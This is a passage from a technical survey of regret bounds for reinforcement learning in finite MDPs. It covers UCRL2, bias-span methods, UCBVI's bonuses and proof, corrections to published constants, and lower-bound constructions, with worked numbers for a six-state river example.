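from any starting state and for all T > 1, where D is the diameter.

### Why the bound contains a diameter

A single bad action can take a learner to a part of the MDP where it gets no reward, and every step it takes to get back adds to its regret. In an episodic task this loss ends with the episode, and in a discounted task distant steps hardly count. An undiscounted task that never restarts has neither limit, so a regret bound has to account for how long it can take to get back. Jaksch and colleagues measured this by the MDP's diameter, which is the average number of steps the fastest route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest.

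In the river, D is about 15.7. Suppose a right stroke in the last state keeps the swimmer there with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back. The best policy is then to swim right everywhere, which earns ρ∗ = 0.857 per step.

The diameter D depends only on the transition probabilities, not on the rewards. It is at least log S/log A − 3, because a learner with few actions can't reach many different states quickly, but it has no upper limit. When D is finite, ρ∗ is the same from every starting state, so regret can be measured against a single value.

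Earlier bounds for E3 and R-MAX in the average-reward setting used a mixing time instead of D. The mixing time is the number of steps an optimal policy needs before its average reward comes within ε of its long-run value, and in some MDPs it is about D/ε. Both algorithms took the mixing time as an input, while UCRL2 doesn't need D as an input.

### UCRL2 step by step

UCRL2 divides its run into phases and follows one policy in each. Jaksch and colleagues call these phases episodes, although nothing restarts. Let t be the step at which a phase begins, and let N(s,a) be the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s before step t, or 1 if that number is zero.

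1. For every pair, compute the average observed reward r̂ and the observed frequencies p̂ of the next states.
2. Treat an MDP as plausible if its rewards r̃ and transition probabilities p̃ satisfy, for every pair,

   |r̃ − r̂| ≤ √(7·log(2SAt/δ) / (2N)) and ‖p̃ − p̂‖₁ ≤ √(14S·log(2At/δ) / N).

3. Among all plausible MDPs and all policies, find a combination whose average reward ρ̃ is within 1/√t of the highest possible.
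4. Follow that policy until it is about to take an action that the learner has already taken in that state as often during this phase as in all earlier phases together. Then start a new phase.

‖p̃ − p̂‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. It can be at most 2. In the river with δ = 0.05, the radius is still 1.08 after a thousand tries of every pair, which rules out very little. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 158,000 tries of every pair.

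Step 3 is a search over infinitely many MDPs. Jaksch and colleagues solved it with *extended value iteration*, which treats the choice of a plausible MDP as part of the choice of action. It starts from u₀ = 0 and repeats

uᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of { r̃(s,a) + max over plausible p of Σ p(s′)·uᵢ(s′) },

where r̃(s,a) is now the highest plausible reward.

The inner maximum has a simple solution, which Strehl and Littman had already used in MBIE. If the radius is d, the solution adds d/2 to the probability of the next state with the highest value and removes the same total from the other states, starting with the one of lowest value. The amount is d/2 because the L1 distance includes both what is added and what is removed.

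Suppose the swimmer has accurate estimates for a right stroke in state 3, and d = 0.2. State 6 has the highest value, so its probability rises from 0 to 0.10. To compensate, the chance of slipping back falls from 0.05 to 0, and the chance of staying put falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The optimistic swimmer therefore plans as if one stroke in ten could carry it straight from state 3 to state 6. Real strokes never do this, and as the data accumulate, d shrinks and the plan assigns the jump a lower probability.

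Without discounting, ordinary value iteration can oscillate without converging if a policy visits states in a fixed cycle. Extended value iteration avoids this because it gives every state, including the best one, some chance of moving to the best state. It stops when the increase uᵢ₊₁(s) − uᵢ(s) varies by less than 1/√t across states, at which point the increase is close to ρ̃.

The doubling rule in step 4 keeps the number of phases small. Each phase doubles the count of at least one pair, unless it ends with a pair's first visit, and no count can double more than about log₂T times. Jaksch and colleagues show that T steps contain at most SA·log₂(8T/(SA)) phases, provided that T ≥ SA. For the river, that is at most 232 phases in a million steps.

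### From the plausible set to the regret bound

The proof first deals with phases in which the true MDP is not plausible. At step t, the chance of this is less than δ/(15t⁶), which falls so quickly that, with high probability, such phases start only within the first T^(1/4) steps. No phase lasts longer than the time before it unless it is a single step, so these early phases add at most √T to the regret in total.

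In all other phases, the true MDP is one of the candidates in step 3. The learner picks a candidate and a policy whose average reward ρ̃ is within 1/√t of the best available, so ρ̃ ≥ ρ∗ − 1/√t. The regret in the phase is therefore at most the sum of ρ̃ − r over its steps, plus a small correction. This bound does not involve the unknown ρ∗, but the proof must still limit how much ρ̃ exceeds the rewards the learner receives.

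That excess depends on the values u from extended value iteration, which differ by at most D between any two states. A learner in state s′ could travel to state s″ by the fastest route and then do whatever is best from there. It would miss at most D rewards on average, each of at most 1, so u(s′) is at most D below u(s″). The bound holds for the true D because the plausible set includes the true transition probabilities, so the fastest route between two states takes no longer on average in the optimistic model than in reality.

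At convergence, each sweep raises u by about ρ̃, which gives

ρ̃ − r̃(s,a) ≈ Σ p̃(s′)·u(s′) − u(s).

Adding the same constant to every value leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so we can replace u by a shifted version w that lies between −D/2 and D/2. Adding and subtracting the true probabilities p then splits the right-hand side into

[ Σ p̃(s′)·w(s′) − Σ p(s′)·w(s′) ] + [ Σ p(s′)·w(s′) − w(s) ].

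The first bracket is the **model error**. Both p̃ and p lie within one radius of p̂, so they are at most two radii apart, and no entry of w exceeds D/2 in size. The model error on one step is therefore at most

D · √(14S·log(2AT/δ) / N).

The second bracket compares the expected value of the next state with the value of the current one. Adding and subtracting the value of the state the learner actually reaches next splits this into two parts. The first part, the difference between the expected value and the value of the state reached, averages zero whatever happened before. A sequence of such terms is called a **martingale difference sequence**. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for these sequences, limits the sum over T steps to about D√(T·log(T/δ)). The remaining part is the difference between successive values of w. Within a phase these differences cancel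 except for the first and last values, so each phase adds at most D. Over all the phases, that makes about DSA·log T.

It remains to add up the model errors, which shrink like 1/√N. If the learner updated its counts after every step, n tries of one pair would contribute

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≈ 2√n.

UCRL2 updates them only between phases, but a count can at most double in the meantime, so the factor of 2 only rises to √2 + 1, or about 2.4. The sum over all pairs is largest when the learner spreads its T steps evenly, with T/(SA) tries each. It is then of order SA·√(T/(SA)) = √(SAT). Multiplying this by the factor D√S in the model error gives

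D√S · √(SAT) = DS√(AT),

up to constants and logarithms. Errors in the rewards add a term of order √(SAT) without the D, so the model error dominates.

For the river, the constant 34·DS is about 3,200. No learner's regret can exceed T, and with δ = 0.05 the bound falls below T only after about 470 million steps.

### The extra √S

The best possible bound is of order √(DSAT), so UCRL2's bound is too large by a factor of up to √(DS). The √S in this factor comes from using an L1 radius for a whole row of transition probabilities. After n samples, the chance that the estimate p̂ is more than x from the true row in L1 distance is at most about 2^S·e^(−nx²/2), where 2^S is the number of possible sets of next states. To keep this chance small, x has to be of order √(S/n).

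If w were a fixed list of numbers, the learner would only need to estimate the average of w over next states, and Hoeffding's inequality would give an error of about D/√n, with no factor of S. But the learner computes w from the same data as p̂, and its optimistic plan may place a high value on states that the sample over-represents. The L1 radius bounds the error for every possible w at once. R-MAX's bound has a second factor of S for a similar reason.

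### When regret grows only logarithmically

UCRL2 can do much better than √T in the long run. Let g be the gap between ρ∗ and the highest average reward that any suboptimal policy earns. With δ = 1/(3T), the expected regret of UCRL2 is less than

34² · D²S²A·log(T) / g + a constant that does not depend on T.

To prove this, Jaksch and colleagues call a phase bad if its regret per step exceeds ε. Repeating the earlier proof for the bad phases alone shows that their total regret over L steps is at most 34·DS√(LA·log(T/δ)). By definition, it is also at least εL, so L is at most 34²·D²S²A·log(T/δ)/ε². The number of steps in bad phases therefore grows only logarithmically with T. With ε = g/2, a suboptimal policy that runs for long enough will produce a bad phase, while each phase with an optimal policy adds at most D to the regret on average.

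The constant depends on how long "long enough" is, and it can be very large. In the river the gap is about 0.86, because a policy that goes left in any state eventually earns at most 0.0005 per step. But under a policy that goes left only in the first state, a swimmer who starts in the last state takes about 65,000 steps on average to drift down to the first, and until then earns almost as much as under the best policy. Each additional state multiplies that time by about seven. The constant therefore grows exponentially with the length of the river, and the logarithmic bound becomes useful only for very large T.

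### From the diameter to the bias span

D can greatly overstate how much reward a learner loses by being in the wrong state. Bartlett and Tewari (2012) give a two-state example in *REGAL*, first presented in 2009. The reward per step is 1−α in the first state and 1 in the second. One action in the first state leads to the second with probability ε, and no action leads back, so D is infinite. Yet a learner in the first state needs only 1/ε steps on average to reach the second, and loses α on each. With α = ε = 0.01, it takes 100 steps and loses a total reward of 1 on average.

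The bias function h∗ captures this loss. Up to a constant, h∗(s) is the total advantage, over an endless run, of starting in state s. It satisfies an average-reward version of the Bellman equation:

h∗(s) + ρ∗ = max over a of { r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)·h∗(s′) }.

Its span, sp(h∗), is the largest value of h∗ minus the smallest, which in the example is α/ε. Bartlett and Tewari proved that h∗(s₂) − h∗(s₁) is at most ρ∗ times the expected travel time from s₁ to s₂ under any policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span therefore never exceeds D. How far it falls below D depends on the task. In the river the span is 0.857 × 15.7, or about 13.5, because the swimmer earns no reward on the way upstream.

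UCRL2's proof does not give a bound in terms of sp(h∗). It uses the span of the values in the optimistic MDP, and although the true diameter limits that span, Jaksch and colleagues could not relate it to the span in the true MDP. REGAL controls it directly. Among the plausible MDPs, it picks the one that maximises

ρ∗(M) − C·sp(h∗(M)),

so it trusts a high average reward less if that reward depends heavily on being in the right place. With the right C, the regret is of order sp(h∗)·S√(AT). Unfortunately, the right C depends on how often the learner will visit each pair in the coming phase. A second version, REGAL.C, avoids this by considering only MDPs with a span of at most H, a limit that the user has to supply. Its regret is of order HS√(AT), but Bartlett and Tewari gave no efficient way to solve its planning problem.

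SCAL solved that problem. After each sweep of value iteration, it lowers any value that is more than c above the smallest one, so the span cannot exceed c. Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound of order c√(ΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any action. In the river Γ is 3. The user still has to know an upper bound c on sp(h∗).

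REGAL.D, a third version of REGAL, seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary by guessing the length of each phase and doubling the guess when it was too short. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found a sign error in the proof. The penalty on the span reduces the regret bound in proportion to the actual length of a phase, but Bartlett and Tewari had used the guessed length, which can be longer, and so overstated the reduction. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric couldn't repair the proof, and suggested that a bound in terms of the span might be impossible without prior knowledge.

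They also addressed a weakness of UCRL2 in MDPs with unreachable states. In a standard taxi problem, the taxi can never reach 100 of the 500 states. UCRL2 continues to plan as if those states gave the maximum reward and every action had a small chance of leading to them, and in their experiments its regret grew in proportion to T. Their algorithm, TUCRL, rules out transitions to unvisited states once it has tried an action often enough, although it allows them again from time to time. It needs no prior knowledge, and its regret is of order D√(ΓSAT), with D, Γ and S measured only on the part of the MDP that the learner can reach and return from.

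### The optimal rate without knowing the span

In 2019, Zhang and Ji's EBF algorithm reached the optimal rate √(sp(h∗)·SAT), but it needed to know the span and had no efficient way to plan. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, removed both limitations. Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, keeps UCRL2's plausible set and its doubling rule, but also uses the data to estimate which bias functions are plausible. It changes extended value iteration in two ways:

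- Projection: after each sweep, it moves the values into the set of plausible bias functions.
- Mitigation: it caps the optimistic value of the next state at Σ p̂(s′)·u(s′) + β, where β comes from Bernstein's inequality.

The cap limits how much sampling error can change one average, as if the learner knew the relevant values in advance. The learner no longer has to guard against every possible error in a row of S probabilities.

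Their bound has a second term of order sp(h∗)·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20). Because T^(9/20) grows almost as fast as √T, the first term dominates only when T exceeds sp(h∗)¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰. For the six-state river, this threshold is about 10⁴⁸ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, cut the burn-in to sp(h∗)²S³A, or about 78,000 steps for the river. Their algorithm, FOCUS, treats the endless task as a discounted one with γ = 1 − 1/T. It adds a Bernstein bonus to each value, keeps the span of the values below a limit H, and solves for all the values together whenever a count doubles.

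Discounted regret is normally the weaker measure, but Zamir and colleagues show that the two kinds of regret differ by at most

(1−γ) · sp(V∗) · T,

where V∗ is the best discounted value. This holds in any weakly communicating MDP, meaning one whose states divide into a group that can all reach each other and a group that every policy eventually leaves for good. In such an MDP sp(V∗) is at most 2·sp(h∗), so with γ = 1 − 1/T the whole difference is at most 2·sp(h∗).

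The leading term of their bound is √(Var·SA), where Var is the sum of the variances of the next state's value over the steps the learner takes. The variance on a single step can be as large as the square of the span, sp(h∗), but the total over T steps is only of order sp(h∗)·T. Substituting this total for Var gives the optimal √(sp(h∗)·SAT). If the environment is deterministic, Var is zero, and the regret of a learner that knows the span hardly grows with T.

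A learner that doesn't know the span can set H = √(T/(S³A)), which grows with T. The burn-in arises because the guarantee applies only once H exceeds twice the span. If the learner knows the span, the burn-in falls to sp(h∗)·S³A, about 5,800 steps for the river. Zamir and colleagues also prove that some penalty for not knowing the span is unavoidable.

| Algorithm | Regret, up to logarithms | Must know a limit on the span | Efficient to run | Burn-in for the optimal rate |
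|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | no | yes | never reaches it |
| REGAL.C | HS√(AT) | yes | no | never reaches it |
| SCAL | c√(ΓSAT) | yes | yes | never reaches it |
| TUCRL | D√(ΓSAT) on the reachable part | no | yes | never reaches it |
| EBF | √(sp(h∗)·SAT) | yes | no | sp(h∗)⁶S⁴A⁴ + sp(h∗)⁶S⁶A² + sp(h∗)³S¹²A³ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(sp(h∗)·SAT) | no | yes | sp(h∗)¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ |
| FOCUS | √(sp(h∗)·SAT) | no | yes | sp(h∗)²S³A |

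Recent work extends these ideas to related problems. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) gives bounds on sample complexity, the number of samples it takes to find a near-optimal policy, that don't require knowing the span. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) covers learners that must also keep the long-run average of a second quantity above a set level. Its algorithm clips values to limit their span, much as SCAL and FOCUS do, but its regret bound grows like T^(2/3), which over a million steps is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

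## How did Azar, Osband and Munos reach the optimal rate for episodic tasks?

Regret bounds for episodic tasks need no diameter, because the restart limits the cost of a mistake to H. UCRL2's approach gives a regret of order HS√(AT) in this setting. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this by a factor of √(HS), to

√(HSAT) = H√(SAK),

once T is large enough. This is the minimax rate for time-homogeneous tasks, although some earlier work had suggested that the limit was H√(SAT).

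Their algorithm, UCBVI ("upper confidence bound value iteration"), has two versions. UCBVI-CH uses a simple bonus and removes the factor of √S. UCBVI-BF bases its bonus on the variance of the next state's value and removes the factor of √H as well. For the six-state river with ten-step episodes and K = 10,000, the largest possible loss is 100,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates are about 27,000 for UCRL2, 11,000 for UCBVI-CH and 3,500 for UCBVI-BF.

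### UCBVI step by step

The learner knows H and the rewards, which are deterministic and lie between 0 and 1. Azar and colleagues note that unknown rewards would add no real difficulty. The transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, so UCBVI pools its data from all steps. PV denotes Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′), the average value of the next state, and V̄ and Q̄ denote the learner's optimistic values.

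1. For every pair, count the number of tries so far, N(s,a), and let P̂(s′|s,a) be the share of them that led to s′.
2. Set V̄ to zero after the last step. Then work backwards from h = H to h = 1, setting Q̄ₕ(s,a) to the smallest of three numbers: H, the value of Q̄ₕ(s,a) in the previous episode, and

   r(s,a) + P̂V̄ₕ₊₁(s,a) + bonus.

A pair the learner has never tried gets the value H. V̄ₕ(s) is the highest Q̄ₕ(s,a) over actions.
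3. Run one episode, always taking the action with the highest Q̄.
4. Add the H new transitions to the data and return to step 1.

Unlike UCRL2, UCBVI plans only in the MDP it has estimated, and it gets its optimism from the bonus, as Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB does. Planning for an episode takes about as much computation as solving a known MDP, but the learner can avoid most of this computation by replanning only when its counts have grown enough, as UCRL2 does.

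### The two bonuses

UCBVI-CH, named after the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, uses the bonus

7HL / √N, with L = ln(5SAT/δ).

This bonus assumes only that values lie between 0 and H. In the ten-step river with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 1,300/√N. It exceeds H until the swimmer has tried a pair about 17,000 times, and before then the data on that pair don't affect its value.

UCBVI-BF, named after the Bernstein and Freedman inequalities, uses a sum of three terms:

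√(8L·Var / N) + 14HL / (3N) + √( 8·Σ P̂(s′)·min(100²H³S²AL² / N′(s′), H²) / N ).

Var is the variance of V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) when the next state s′ follows the estimated probabilities P̂. N′(s′) is the number of times the learner has been in s′ at step h+1. The first two terms come from the version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the sample variance. The third is a correction needed because the learner doesn't know V∗.

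A left stroke in the river always has the same result, so Var is zero and the first term vanishes. The full bonus then falls to 1 after about 2,200 tries, while the simple bonus takes 1.7 million.

### Why the values stay optimistic

For UCBVI-CH, the proof of optimism works backwards through the episode, and Belomestny and colleagues give it in a few lines. After the last step, V̄ and V∗ are both zero. Now suppose that V̄ₕ₊₁ is at least V∗ₕ₊₁ in every state. If neither of the two limits in step 2 applies, then for any pair

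Q̄ₕ − Qₕ∗ = bonus + P̂V̄ₕ₊₁ − PV∗ₕ₊₁ ≥ bonus + (P̂ − P)V∗ₕ₊₁.

The right-hand side is at least zero if the bonus is larger than the error (P̂ − P)V∗ₕ₊₁. The limits in step 2 preserve optimism because Qₕ∗ never exceeds H and the previous episode's Q̄ was already optimistic.

The bonus therefore only has to cover the error in one number, the estimated average of V∗ over next states. V∗ doesn't depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality limits this error to about H√(L/N), without the extra √S from UCRL2's L1 radius.

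### The correction term

Optimism alone does not bound the regret, because the learner plans with V̄, and V̄ does depend on the data. Let π be the policy for one episode, and let gₕ be V̄ₕ − Vₕ^π in the state that the learner reaches at step h. Since V̄ is at least V∗, the regret of the episode is at most g₁. Both values start with the same action, so the rewards cancel, and gₕ is at most the sum of four terms:

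- the bonus,
- the estimation error (P̂ − P)V∗ₕ₊₁,
- the correction (P̂ − P)(V̄ₕ₊₁ − V∗ₕ₊₁),
- the average gap at the next step, P(V̄ₕ₊₁ − V^πₕ₊₁).

The average gap equals gₕ₊₁ plus zero-mean noise. The correction is harder to bound because it is the product of two quantities that both depend on the data. But both shrink as the learner gathers data, so their product shrinks faster than either.

To make this precise, Azar and colleagues apply Bernstein's inequality to each transition probability separately. In the tidier version of the proof by Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, the error in P̂(s′) is at most

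√(2P(s′)L / N) + 2L / (3N).

What happens next depends on how often the learner should have seen s′, which is N·P(s′) times on average.

- If N·P(s′) is at least 2H²L, the square root is at most P(s′)/H. All such states together add at most 1/H of the average gap at the next step.
- If N·P(s′) is smaller, the square root is below 2HL/N. The gap in any state is at most H and there are at most S such states, so together they add at most 2SH²L/N.

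In the ten-step river, 2H²L is about 4,200. The swimmer slips back on a right stroke with probability 0.05, so it has to make about 84,000 right strokes from a state before slipping back falls into the first group.

Putting the pieces together gives

gₕ ≤ (1 + 1/H)·gₕ₊₁ + bonus + estimation error + noise + a term of order SH²L/N.

Each step back through the episode multiplies the later terms by 1 + 1/H. Over H steps, the terms grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is always below e, or about 2.72. With H = 10, the factor is 2.59. If the multiplier were 2 at each step, errors could grow by a factor of 2^H.

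The last step is to add up these terms over all episodes. By the counting argument in Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's proof, the sum of 1/√N over the run is of order √(SAT). The bonuses and the estimation errors therefore each add

H√(SAT) = H^(3/2)·√(SAK),

up to logarithms. The noise adds about H√T, which does not depend on S or A. The terms of order SH²L/N add about H²S²AL², because the sum of 1/N is only of order SA·L. The number of states still enters this last part as S², but the part grows only logarithmically with T.

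Belomestny and colleagues show that splitting off V∗ removes a factor of √S from the regret bound for UCBVI with the simple bonus in time-inhomogeneous tasks. When they bound the error in P̂V̄ with an L1 radius, as in the proof for UCRL2, they get UCRL2's rate of √(H³S²AT). When they split off V∗, they get √(H³SAT).

### The law of total variance

The simple bonus allows for a variance of order H² at each of the H steps in an episode. The variances over a whole episode add up to much less than order H³, as in Lattimore and Hutter's bound for discounted tasks.

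To see why, follow a policy π through an episode and let

dₕ = rₕ + V^πₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − V^πₕ(sₕ).

This is how much step h changes the total reward that the learner can expect. By the Bellman equation, dₕ is zero on average whatever happened before, and its average square is the variance of the next state's value. In the sum over an episode, all the intermediate values cancel:

d₁ + … + d_H = (r₁ + … + r_H) − V^π₁(s₁).

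Now square both sides and take averages. On the left, each product of two different d's averages zero, because the later one averages zero given everything before it. Only the squares remain, so

E[ sum of the one-step variances ] = variance of the total reward ≤ H².

This is the law of total variance applied along an episode. The proof above follows Chen and colleagues, who call this bound the key ingredient of the optimal rate.

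We can check this on the river. A swimmer in the fifth state has three steps left and always swims right. The total reward is 2 with probability 0.3325, 1 with probability 0.2275 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.761. After the first stroke, the value of the next state is 1.95, 0.35 or 0, with a variance of 0.608. The variance at the second stroke depends on where the swimmer is, and averages 0.153. The third stroke adds no variance because the episode ends after it. The sum of 0.608 and 0.153 is 0.761, the variance of the total reward.

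The one-step variances of the next state's value add up to at most H² over an episode, whereas bounding each one separately by H² would give a total of H³. The average is therefore at most H per step, so the next state's value typically has a standard deviation of about √H instead of H. Azar and colleagues describe the errors as adding up over an episode as if they were independent, in proportion to √H.

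### From variances to the optimal rate

The main part of the variance-based bonus is √(v/N), where v is the variance of the next state's value. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the variances from the counts:

Σ √(v/N) ≤ √(Σ v) · √(Σ 1/N).

Over K episodes, the variances add up to about KH² at most, and the sum of 1/N is of order SA, up to a logarithm. The product is

√(KH²) · √(SA) = H√(SAK).

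If v were H² on each of the KH steps, the first sum would be KH³ and the result would be H^(3/2)·√(SAK), the rate for the simple bonus. The same calculation bounds the estimation errors (P̂ − P)V∗, using Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's.

One step is missing. The law of total variance applies to V^π under the true probabilities, while the bonus contains the variance of V̄ under the estimated ones. The difference between the two depends mainly on V̄² − (V^π)². Since both values lie between 0 and H, this is at most 2H(V̄ − V^π), which is 2H times the gap that the proof is already trying to bound. If U is the bound on the regret, then

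U ≲ √( SA·(HT + H²U) ), up to logarithms.

U now appears on both sides, but under a square root on the right. Any number x with x ≤ α + β√x is at most 2α + β², so U is at most of order √(HSAT) + H²SA.

The difference between the variances also includes a term of order H²S√(AT), which comes from an L1 bound on the transition probabilities. This term matters little inside the square root, because HT is larger once T exceeds H²S²A. Azar and colleagues set aside the first 250HS²AL episodes and assume the largest possible loss, H, in each.

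They credit the variance argument to Munos and Moore (1999), Lattimore and Hutter, and, for learning from a simulator, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013). UCBVI has no simulator, so its counts depend on which states its own policies reach, and the proof has to add up variances and counts along the learner's actual path.

### A variance the learner does not know

To guarantee optimism, the bonus must cover (P̂ − P)V∗, and the likely size of that error depends on the variance of V∗. The learner can compute only the variance of V̄, which may be far too small. Before the first episode, V̄ equals H in every state, so its variance is zero however much V∗ varies.

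The third term of the bonus makes up the difference. Under the estimated probabilities,

Var(V∗) ≤ 2·Var(V̄) + 2·P̂(V̄ − V∗)²,

so the learner needs a limit on V̄ − V∗ in each possible next state s′. Azar and colleagues get one by applying their regret analysis to the visits to s′ at step h+1 alone. The gaps V̄ − V^π on those visits add up to something that grows like √N′, so the average gap shrinks like 1/√N′. V̄ never rises from one episode to the next, because step 2 of the algorithm keeps the lower of the old and new values. Its current excess over V∗ is therefore no larger than the average gap on past visits, which gives

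V̄(s′) − V∗(s′) ≤ 100·√(H³S²AL² / N′(s′)).

The third term contains the square of this. The proof uses optimism and a regret bound to establish each other, but it isn't circular because the induction follows the order in which the learner computes the values, and each step relies only on earlier ones.

The third term stays large in practice. Its limit of H² applies until N′ exceeds 100²HS²AL². The learner can be in s′ at step h+1 only once per episode, so in the ten-step river the limit applies for at least the first 7 billion episodes. Until then the third term is about 2.8H/√N, which grows with H just as the simple bonus does. Chen and colleagues leave the term out. Their version of UCBVI follows a later algorithm called MVP and has only a variance term and a term of order H/N. It still reaches the optimal rate for time-inhomogeneous tasks.

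### The two theorems and their corrections

Both theorems hold with probability at least 1−δ, and in both of them L = ln(5HSAT/δ). As Azar and colleagues printed them in 2017, the regret of UCBVI-CH is at most

20·H^(3/2)·L√(SAK) + 250·H²S²AL²,

and the regret of UCBVI-BF is at most

30·HL√(SAK) + 2500·H²S²AL² + 4·H^(3/2)·√(KL).

The first term of UCBVI-BF's regret bound has the optimal rate and, up to constants and logarithms, is at least as large as the second once T ≥ H³S³A. The third term comes from the random noise and is no larger than the first if SA ≥ H. The ten-step river meets this condition because SA is 12, and its H³S³A is 432,000 steps. Azar and colleagues believed that a more careful analysis could replace H²S²A with HS²A, and left open whether UCBVI's approach could match the lower bound for small T. Later algorithms have removed the burn-in, the number of steps required before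 the optimal rate holds.

Drago and colleagues found two mistakes in these results. The theorem for UCBVI-CH gives T ≥ HS³A as the condition for the first term to dominate, but comparing the two terms gives T ≥ H²S³A. For the river, that means 43,200 steps instead of 4,320. The original appendix leads to the correct condition, so the mistake is only in the statement of the theorem.

The other mistake affects the bounds themselves. The recursion over the steps of an episode multiplies the regret by up to e. Azar and colleagues include this factor in the lemma about the recursion but leave it out when they add up the terms, so their final constants are too small by a factor of about 2.7.

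Drago and colleagues also tightened the bonuses. They cut the simple bonus from 7HL/√N to 2HL/√N, with L now equal to ln(5HSAT/δ). In the river, the simple bonus now exceeds H for only about the first 1,750 tries of a pair, down from 17,000. In the variance-based bonus, they replaced both 8s with 4s, halved the middle term and lowered 100² to 84². The table compares the resulting constants.

| Term | Printed in 2017 | With the missing e | Tightened in 2025 |
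|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-CH: H^(3/2)·L√(SAK) | 20 | 54 | 10e ≈ 27 |
| UCBVI-CH: H²S²AL² | 250 | 680 | 8e/3 ≈ 7 |
| UCBVI-BF: HL√(SAK) | 30 | 82 | 24e ≈ 65 |
| UCBVI-BF: H²S²AL² | 2,500 | 6,800 | 616e ≈ 1,670 |
| UCBVI-BF: H^(3/2)·√(KL) | 4 | 11 | 4e ≈ 11 |

Even the tightened bounds are uninformative for runs of ordinary length. Regret can never exceed HK, and in the ten-step river with δ = 0.05, the bound for UCBVI-CH falls below HK only after about 89 million episodes. The bound for UCBVI-BF takes about 1.6 billion because its constant on the H²S²AL² term is much larger. UCBVI-BF has the better rate, but its bound becomes the smaller of the two only after roughly 500 billion episodes. In Drago and colleagues' experiments, however, UCBVI-BF clearly outperformed UCBVI-CH within 100,000 episodes.

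## How close are the bounds to the best possible?

In the same paper as UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues proved a lower bound for tasks that never restart. For any learner, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D on which the expected regret after T steps is at least

0.015 · √(DSAT).

The theorem requires S and A to be at least 10, D at least 20·log S/log A, and T at least DSA.

### One slightly better action

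The construction starts from two states, with a reward of 0 per step in the first and 1 per step in the second. Every action in the second state leads back to the first with probability p = 4/D. In the first state, one good action leads to the second with probability p + ε, and every other action does so with probability p. A learner that never uses the good action spends half its time in each state and averages a reward of 0.5 per step in the long run, while one that always uses it averages (p + ε)/(2p + ε).

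Suppose that D = 40, so p = 0.1, and let ε = 0.01. The best policy earns an average reward of 0.11/0.21, or about 0.524, per step, and missing the good action lowers this by about 0.024. In general the loss is close to Dε/16. It grows with D because each move to the second state brings reward for about D/4 steps.

To recognise the good action, the learner has to distinguish a probability of 0.11 from one of 0.10. That takes on the order of p/ε² tries, or about 1,000 here. Detecting the same difference ε in a nearly fair coin would take about 2,500 tries, because the outcomes vary more. Since p is proportional to 1/D, the number of tries is of order 1/(Dε²).

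The full environment contains about S/2 copies of this pair of states, with about A/2 actions in each, and only one copy has a good action. Extra actions connect the copies in a tree, so that the learner can move between them quickly. It has about SA/4 candidates to test, and testing one reveals nothing about the others. Ignoring constants, there are two possibilities:

- The learner finds the good action. This takes SA/(Dε²) steps at a cost of Dε each, or SA/ε in total.
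- The run ends first. The learner then loses Dε on each of T steps, or TDε in total.

The good action is easy to find when ε is large, and missing it adds little regret when ε is small. The worst case is therefore in between, at ε = √(SA/(DT)), where searching for the good action and missing it each add regret of √(DSAT).

The hard environment therefore depends on T. If ε is fixed and T grows, a good learner eventually finds the good action, so this lower bound does not contradict UCRL2's logarithmic regret bound.

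The constant 0.015 needs correcting because the printed proof supports only about a quarter of it. The proof's last line has D/4 in place of D and at most SA/4 in place of SA. The correction doesn't change the rate.

Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that this lower bound had the right powers of S and D, rather than UCRL2's upper bound. PMEVI-DT and FOCUS later confirmed the conjecture by reaching the rate √(sp(h∗)·SAT), which is never larger than √(DSAT). In general, no learner can improve on this dependence on the span. In the two-state environment the span is about D/8, so the two rates agree up to a constant.

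Upper and lower bounds can match in rate and still be far apart in value. With S = A = 10, D = 20, δ = 0.05 and 100 billion steps, UCRL2's upper bound on regret is about 36 billion and the printed lower bound is about 210,000, a ratio of about 170,000. The rates differ by a factor of √(DS), which is about 14 here, and constants and logarithms account for the remaining factor of about 12,000.

### The right moment, the right branch, the right action

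Replacing the diameter D with the horizon H suggests a lower bound of √(H²SAK) for episodic tasks. Theorists had used this rate for years, but Domingues and colleagues knew of no precise proof of it, and of only a proof sketch for the higher rate, √(H³SAK), in time-inhomogeneous tasks. Their paper, *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proves both bounds with one family of environments.

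Each episode starts in a waiting state, where the learner may stay for up to H/3 steps. When it leaves, it walks down a tree, choosing a branch with each action, until it reaches one of at least S/4 leaves. Any action there leads to a good state or a bad state with probability 1/2 each, except that one combination of step, leaf and action makes the good state slightly more likely. The learner then remains in the state it reached until the episode ends. Only the good state gives reward, and only after the full waiting period is over, so the learner loses no reward by waiting.

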